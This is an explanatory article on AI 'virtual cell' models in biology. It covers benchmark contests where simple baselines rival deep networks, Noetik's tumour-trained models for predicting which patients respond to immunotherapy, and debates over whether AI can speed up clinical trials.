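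Turbine came 15th with a regression that statisticians first described in 1970, and Lapierre came 38th with a similar one. Both worked on averaged profiles, so they had one data point per gene and ignored the differences between individual cells. Lapierre explains why so little was enough. Other laboratories had already turned down the contest's test genes in other cell lines and published the results. If turning down genes g and h has similar effects in K562, it will probably have similar effects in H1 too, so his regression predicted

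effect of g in H1 ≈ Σ w_gh × (measured effect of h in H1)

summed over the training genes h, with the weights w_gh derived from how well the effects matched elsewhere. He suspects that many deep networks arrive at the same trick by a longer route. Neither kind of method coped well with genes whose effects in H1 were unlike their effects in other cells.

A generative deep learning model from Altos Labs, pretrained on about 7 million cells, had the best average rank over seven metrics and won a separate prize for all-round performance. Turbine's regression came third in that ranking.

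### The 2026 round and newer models

For the second round, Arc gave contestants no perturbation data from the test cell lines, only untreated cells and a list of 300 genes. The final ranking used six metrics and three unfamiliar lines. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the cells biologists most want to know about, such as rare types and diseased cells that won't grow faithfully in a dish, are difficult or impossible to perturb directly.

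Illumina won in November with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), which draws on Arc's own analysis. Two independent researchers calling themselves FlowState came second with 0.3348, and Xaira came third with 0.3263. The top five all started from the measured effects of the same knockdowns in other cells and adjusted them to the new cell line. Even Xaira blended X-Cell's predictions with existing measurements. Public data on K562 already covered 277 of the 300 genes, and data on two other lines covered 298.

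Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas for its lead in the headline of its announcement. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the machines that produce such data, but the margin gives the claim some support, since only 0.02 separated second place from seventh. Illumina also used a more careful statistical method for weighing conflicting experiments, so it's unclear how much of the lead came from data. FlowState had no private data and cleaned and aligned 222 public datasets from 128 studies.

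Arc's analysis found that all the leading models underestimated how much a knockdown's effects differ between cell lines. For the same knockdown, the ten best models' predictions had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 across cell lines, compared with 0.55 for the measured effects. The models also predicted too many changes. A knockdown typically altered 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. Scores fell noticeably on U-87MG, a brain-tumour line in which knockdowns had wider effects. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little to what a measurement from another cell line provides.

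Illumina's entry is a real advance on the rest of the field, but it can't replace experiments. Other models may be stronger on other tests. In *Virtual Cell literature dump*, ekernf01 singles out Synthesize Bio's GEM-1 for what seems to be strong performance on genes and drugs absent from its training data.

General language models are unexpectedly competitive at this task. Genentech's *Benchmark · Phenotypic Screen Prediction* (2026) uses 1,920 published CRISPR screens to test predictions of which genes matter most for some behaviour of the cell, such as its survival. General models did better than language models built for biology and networks trained on the task, though all scored far below the estimated ceiling. The leaders were Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, and their makers have since released newer models. This fits a result from Csendes and colleagues, whose random forest did about as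 well with embeddings of written descriptions of genes as with Gene Ontology. Decades of papers seem to contain knowledge about perturbations that RNA counts alone don't. Genentech's *Benchmark leaderboard* also gives a familiar reason for caution, because simply ranking genes by how often they turned up in earlier screens was surprisingly competitive.

### Noisy data or bad metrics

Defenders of deep models reply that the tests are flawed, and they are partly right. Lapierre split the cells for each knockdown in the 2025 data into two halves and used one half to "predict" the other. This scored only about 39% at finding changed genes, so even a repeat of the experiment would have failed by that measure. The metric had counted many barely active genes as changed because of one or two stray molecules. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* adds that many perturbations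 have small effects, so predicting no change, or the average change, is a strong strategy by construction. *PerturBench* (2024) faults several of the critical studies, including an early version of the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, for relying on squared error alone.

The published version of that study addresses the last complaint, since it also used Pearson delta and several other selections of genes, and the overall result stayed the same. Noise is harder to dismiss, because a flexible network is more likely than an average to fit noise as if it were signal. Noise may also have exaggerated the gap that Arc found in 2026, since random error makes measured effects look less alike than they are. But even if noise explains why the networks do worse, a laboratory working with today's data is still better off with the simpler method. The review *Representation learning of single-cell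 RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

A better test might drop the 20,000 RNA values. In slides for an industry workshop, Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) suggest predicting traits such as how fast cells multiply or whether T cells become exhausted. Turbine likewise recommends judging a model on its intended application, such as predicting whether cells survive. By that standard, the laboratory tests that followed CellGemma's virtual screens are more informative than another leaderboard.

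### Unseen genes, unseen cells, unseen patients

A model could save an experiment in several situations, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. Csendes and colleagues distinguish a new perturbation in a familiar cell type from a known perturbation in a new cell type. The 2025 contest officially tested new genes, but contestants could look up the effects of perturbing the same genes in other cells. The 2026 contest tested new cells, and almost all the genes had already been perturbed elsewhere. A simulator would be most useful for a gene that nobody has perturbed anywhere, in a cell type that nobody has perturbed either, but neither contest tested this to any real extent.

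Some benchmarks do hold out whole patients. *scArchon* trains nine tools on how cells from some groups respond to a stimulus, infection or treatment, then tests their predictions for a cell type, species or patient left out of the training. Simple methods are competitive here too. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports this for four datasets. In these tests, the model has already been trained on the same treatment in other groups, and it predicts RNA levels, not whether the patient recovers.

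To replace an experiment in a dish, a model would have to match the result about as closely as a repeat of the experiment would, and more closely than the best existing measurement from another cell line. Turbine thinks the 2025 contest showed that models can approach this standard for certain perturbations when they have relevant data, but says its own tests show that predictions still don't carry over reliably between types of experiment. A standard for patients is hard to set because nobody can give the same tumour two different treatments from the same starting point and compare the results.

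## Tumour data from patients and the pace of drug discovery

Mahajan would avoid the problem with cell lines by training models on patients' tumours instead. Nobody would then have to work out what a result in a dish means for a person, he argues. He would also use the model in clinical trials, later in a drug's development than most virtual cells. Phase 1 trials mainly look at safety and dose, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials usually compare it with the standard treatment in many patients. In his September 2025 essay on Owl Posting, he writes that almost no other virtual-cell project aims at clinical trials, because the work is so hard.

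### Noetik's data and OCTO-VC

By then Noetik had data on 77 million cells from about 2,500 patients with more than a dozen kinds of cancer. For each tumour, its laboratory had collected spatial measurements of RNA and protein, the DNA sequence of the genes, and an H&E slide, the pink and purple stained section that pathologists use to diagnose cancer. OCTO-VC learns only from the RNA of about 1,000 genes. To predict a cell's RNA from its neighbours, it has to learn how a cell's state relates to its surroundings, which it couldn't learn from broken-up tissue. According to Business Wire, the model has 1.5 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the largest Geneformer.

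For Mahajan's purpose, the dataset is smaller than its cell count suggests. It has about 31,000 cells per patient, but a model that predicts drug responses has at most one example per patient, because each patient either responds to a drug or doesn't. Noetik may not have response data for most of the 2,500 patients, and in Mahajan's main case study it had 39 examples.

### Sorting 39 patients

Some tumour cells carry a protein, PD-L1, that binds to the PD-1 receptor on T cells and suppresses them. Anti-PD-1 drugs block this binding so that the T cells can attack. Doctors commonly consider patients for these drugs if at least 1% of their tumour cells carry PD-L1, but roughly half of the patients who meet this threshold don't respond.

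Noetik had samples from 15 responders and 24 non-responders, all of whom had passed the 1% test. The team used OCTO-VC to turn each tumour into an embedding, then reduced each embedding to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Most responders fell in the lower right of a plot of those numbers. The team then trained a simple classifier on the data, and Owl Posting describes its predictions as better than chance.

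Always guessing "non-responder" would be right for 24 of the 39 patients, or 62%. A classifier would need to be right for about 30 of 39 new patients, or 77%, for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Mahajan doesn't report a test on patients the classifier hadn't already seen, so his essay doesn't show how well it would do on new ones. In the classifier's favour, OCTO-VC learned its embeddings without access to the patients' responses, and a simple classifier with two inputs has little capacity to memorise 39 patients.

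Mahajan also compares the model with a baseline that was too easy to beat, the 1% rule. Every patient had passed it, so it couldn't separate them. He mentions that the predicted responders had more CD8 T cells, which kill tumour cells, inside their tumours. Counting those cells might therefore have sorted the patients about as well as the model did, but he doesn't report trying it.

A second case study is harder to check because Mahajan does not name the drug, the company or the marker. Regulators had halted a late-stage trial after the drug worked only in what he calls Subgroup Z. Noetik's team searched OCTO-VC's embeddings for a feature that was common in Subgroup Z and made sense given how the drug works. They found one that was also common in another large group of patients. Mahajan concludes that the drug company's entry criteria are too strict. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but he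 has no response data for the additional patients, and the trial found no benefit outside Subgroup Z.

### Simulated knockouts and a reader's objection

Mahajan's favourite is a simulated knockout screen for lung cancers with mutations in both KRAS and STK11, which respond poorly to immunotherapy. The team used OCTO-VC to predict the RNA of a CD8 T cell placed in each tumour, removed the tumour's genes one at a time, and looked for removals that raised the predicted expression of GZMA, a gene linked to the T cell's ability to kill. The top hit was an adhesion protein, "Target A". An earlier laboratory study had found that blocking it raised the expression of a related gene, and two human trials of drugs against it had given mixed results.

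He warns that the predicted effects are "not at all guaranteed to be causal, merely strongly correlated". OCTO-VC was trained on undisturbed tumours, so it has trouble distinguishing cause from correlation, like any network trained to fill in blanks. Yet he then suggests that the two trials had enrolled the patients least likely to benefit, which depends on the screen's predicted effects being causal.

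A reader raised the problem with Mahajan in the comments under *Joining Noetik* on Owl Posting. The reader had spent much of a PhD testing predictions of this kind and found OCTO-VC's online demonstration "very worrisome". The reader described a "growing graveyard" of similar models that seemed to do worse than predicting the mean of their training data, and listed eight evaluations, including those by Ahlmann-Eltze and Csendes and their colleagues. The reader also objected that the demonstration showed only a few successes, which Noetik seemed to have picked by starting from known effects. The reader wanted to see the model correctly predict no effect for perturbations that have none, or else a test that started from the model's top predictions.

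Mahajan replied "That's fair!" and said he hoped future reports would discuss negative cases. The September screen met one of the requests by starting from the model's top prediction, but he still reported no negative cases. The objection weakens the anti-PD-1 study less, because sorting patients only requires embeddings that correlate with response. Mahajan calls this the most reliable way to use such a model.

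Another reader asked whether predictions about patients would eventually need data from 10,000 to 100,000 people or more. Mahajan called that an open question and said he was much more optimistic in the short term about generating hypotheses. He was most hopeful about a partnership with Agenus, which develops cancer immunotherapies.

### The Agenus trial

That partnership has produced the best evidence so far for Noetik's approach, though with a different model, TARIO-2, which infers the activity of nearly 19,000 genes across a tumour from an H&E slide alone. Buntz (2026) reports in *Noetik's TARIO-2* that the training data pair such slides with RNA and protein measurements, and covered more than 5,000 patients by June 2026. Neither Buntz nor Agenus reports how OCTO-VC performed on the same trial, so the result supports training on tumours in general more than it supports OCTO-VC.

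Agenus is testing a pair of antibodies, botensilimab and balstilimab, against a form of colorectal cancer that rarely responds to immunotherapy. The response rate was 20% among 123 patients, according to OncoDaily's *Agenus’ Investigator’s Forum 2025* (2025). Nobody knew how to predict which patients would respond. Noetik had slides and response data for 49 colorectal patients. Of the 30% that the model ranked highest, 64% had responded, compared with 9% of the rest.

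Those percentages fit 9 responders among the 14 patients in the top group and 3 among the other 35. Predicting that no patient would respond would then be right for 37 of the 49 patients (76%), while predicting a response only for patients in the top group would be right for 41 (84%). Chance does not easily explain the difference in response rates between the groups, but with only 14 patients in the top group, its true response rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 87%.

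Buntz also reports an AUROC of 0.81 for TARIO-2, which means that a randomly chosen responder would score higher than a randomly chosen non-responder 81% of the time. Two other models that read H&E slides, GigaPath and H-Optimus-0, scored 0.68 and 0.44. H-Optimus-0, a well-known model, did worse than chance (0.50), which is a sign of how noisy such a small test is. By a rough calculation from the patient numbers, TARIO-2's 95% confidence interval is about 0.65 to 0.97, which includes GigaPath's score.

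This test was better than the one on 39 patients because Noetik pretrained TARIO-2 without the trial's samples and used cross-validation. In cross-validation, the team fits the final predictor to some of the patients, scores the others, and repeats this until every patient has a score from a predictor that was not fitted to their data. But the test was still retrospective, because the outcomes already existed. Noetik's chief executive, Ron Alfa, says the company needs to run its own trial to show that the method works before outcomes are known.

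Agenus (2026) also reports that, at any given time, patients in the top group were dying at about 18% of the rate of the others. But everyone in the analysis received both drugs, so the model may partly have identified people who would have lived longer on any treatment. For patients with ovarian cancer and sarcoma, the announcement mentions only "supportive trends". A much stronger test would be to score the patients in Agenus's ongoing phase 3 colorectal cancer trial before anyone knows the outcomes.

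Other groups have reached similar results with different data. STORM, described in *A Multimodal Foundation Model of Spatial Transcriptomics and Histology for Biological Discovery* (2026), was trained on 1.2 million spatial RNA profiles with matching slides. It improved predictions of immunotherapy response and survival for 7,245 patients in 23 groups, which is much broader support for learning from tissue than Noetik has published. COMPASS uses ordinary bulk RNA sequencing, which averages over all the cells in a sample. Consultant360's *COMPASS AI Model Predicts Immunotherapy Response* says that it outperformed the next-best methods across 16 groups of patients and also worked on cancer types left out of its training. Noetik's spatial data would have to give better predictions than this cheaper kind to justify its cost.

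### Twenty candidates per approval

Mahajan cares about sorting patients because of a larger argument about what slows medicine down. In the *Asterisk* interview, he says that drug developers rarely lack interesting ideas, but that testing each one is enormously expensive. He compares designing better molecules to improving a shot, and running better trials to improving the ability to shoot, which he thinks matters far more. He still values molecule design, and calls BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to stick to a chosen target, transformative for well-studied targets. But if testing is the bottleneck, more good designs mostly add to the number of candidates waiting to be tested.

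Mahajan puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95% and would consider lowering it to 70% a success. A company needs an average of 20 candidates per approval at a 95% failure rate and about 3.3 at 70%, so the same number of candidates would yield six times as many drugs.

Sorting patients can help because a drug that works only in some people looks weak when a trial averages over everyone. Suppose a drug helps 30% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is then 30% of the effect in the patients it helps. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a trial in everyone needs about 11 times as many patients as a trial in the 30% alone. Even counting the people it screens out, a company running the smaller trial would have to find fewer than a third as many people.

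But choosing patients better cannot help a drug that works for nobody or is too toxic. Of every 100 cancer drug candidates, 95 now fail. To reach Mahajan's target, 25 of those 95 would have to work well enough for approval in patients whom a model could identify. He points out that papers on failed trials usually report a small fraction of patients who did respond, but he does not estimate how many of those drugs could have succeeded with better-chosen patients.

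### His own case against AI in trials

Mahajan had argued nearly the opposite shortly before he joined Noetik, in *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, an Owl Posting essay from May 2025 that he also marked as an Argument. He had first written 7,400 words in favour of AI in trials, but changed his mind after speaking to five people in or around the industry.

His reasoning is financial. A drug's expected value is its chance of success times what it would earn, minus what it costs to develop. An AI tool may raise the chance of success by finding patients who should not take the drug, but excluding them reduces what the drug would earn, and checking the tool's advice adds to the development cost. A hypothetical drug with a 30% chance of earning $1 billion and a development cost of $150 million has an expected value of $150 million. If a model raises the chance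 to 50% by excluding half the market, the expected value falls to $100 million. Mahajan estimates that changing a trial's rules partway through also costs $150,000 to $300,000 and takes three to six months. He concluded that such tools should be used before trials begin.

By September, he was writing on Owl Posting that the clinical stage was where virtual cells could add something concrete in the short term. This conflicts with his May argument less for some drugs than for others. A drug that would otherwise fail earns nothing, so finding even a small group of patients who benefit raises Z. In the Subgroup Z case, following the model's recommendation would have widened the market. The May argument still applies to a drug that looks likely to win approval for everyone, since its owner has little reason to ask who doesn't need it.

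He had also conceded that the resistance might be cultural, because nobody in those meetings expects to understand what a drug does in the body, and that it could fade once models are shown to work.

### What the FDA authorised

In an Owl Posting essay on the complexity of cancer, Mahajan argues that no single new marker is likely to add much to the ones doctors already use, but that many weak markers together might. Twenty yes-or-no markers define more than a million groups of patients, too many for any trial to test, so he would have a model combine them. As evidence that attitudes are shifting, he cites ArteraAI Prostate, a program that reads biopsy slides from men with prostate cancer. He was astonished that the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, had accepted a model whose reasoning no human can follow, and that it had done so based on samples from past trials. By his account,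 the test gives a risk score and, for high-risk patients, advice on whether they would benefit from abiraterone, a hormone therapy.

In its letter of 31 July, the FDA (2025) authorised the software only to estimate a man's risk of his cancer spreading, and of dying from it, within 10 years. The authorisation doesn't cover predictions about any drug, and a man at high risk may gain nothing from a particular treatment. The software did well at measuring risk. Among 886 patients at three American sites, the cancer spread within 10 years in an estimated 28.1% of the high-risk group and 3.3% of the low-risk group, according to the FDA's summary of its decision.

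The advice on hormone therapy comes from a laboratory test that the company also sells, and Mahajan seems to have confused the two products. Artera says in its brochure that American treatment guidelines recommend the test for predicting who will benefit from a short course of hormone therapy. So a model does already guide treatment, but the FDA's decision isn't evidence of that.

ArteraAI is weaker support for virtual cells. Mahajan says its network appears to be a basic ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition design unrelated to RNA or simulated cells. But its training data included many patient outcomes, among them 1,133 cases in which the cancer had spread, while Noetik's colorectal analysis had about 12 responders.

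### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster progress than Mahajan's argument would suggest. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, quotes the forecast along with the limits Amodei concedes, including poor data, slow experiments, the complexity of living things and, later on, clinical trials. McCarty shares the ambition and hopes to see an accurate virtual cell in his lifetime, but he thinks faster experiments and better measurements have to come first. Biologists still can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it.

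Amodei has since become more optimistic about trials. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, quotes him telling the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that as AI designs better drugs, trials will go much faster and might take one year. OpenAI, which also has reason to be hopeful about AI, puts the median clinical development time for innovative drugs at 8.3 years. It also reports that the average trial length rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. At the median pace, a drug would have to enter trials within the first 20 months of Amodei's decade to reach patients before the decade ends.

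He is right that better drugs would help. Testing a drug with twice the effect takes roughly a quarter as many patients, and recruiting fewer people takes less time. But even a small trial must run until its outcomes are known, and Mahajan notes that Alzheimer's trials can take decades to reach their main endpoint. Companies are looking for early signs in patients' data that could stand in for the final result, and Unlearn.AI uses records from past trials to simulate the patients who would otherwise receive no drug. Teslo objects more broadly that the biggest barriers to progress today are rarely a lack of intelligence. A commenter on Asimov Press replied that a sufficiently capable AI would probably find better ways of testing drugs than those now in use. That may well be true, but somebody would first have to check the new methods against the old ones, and regulators and patients would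 still have to trust them.

Mahajan is less critical of Amodei's forecast than his argument about bottlenecks might suggest. He told *Asterisk* that he struggles to call it clearly incorrect and thinks it is "directionally true" in fields where someone can check the answers. His example is Ellen Zhong, who applied a new deep-learning method to old electron-microscope data and found proteins nobody knew were there. He says much of biology has no such check. He also doubts that AI would make new fields appear overnight, because hundreds of thousands of researchers already search the literature and are good at finding insights in it.
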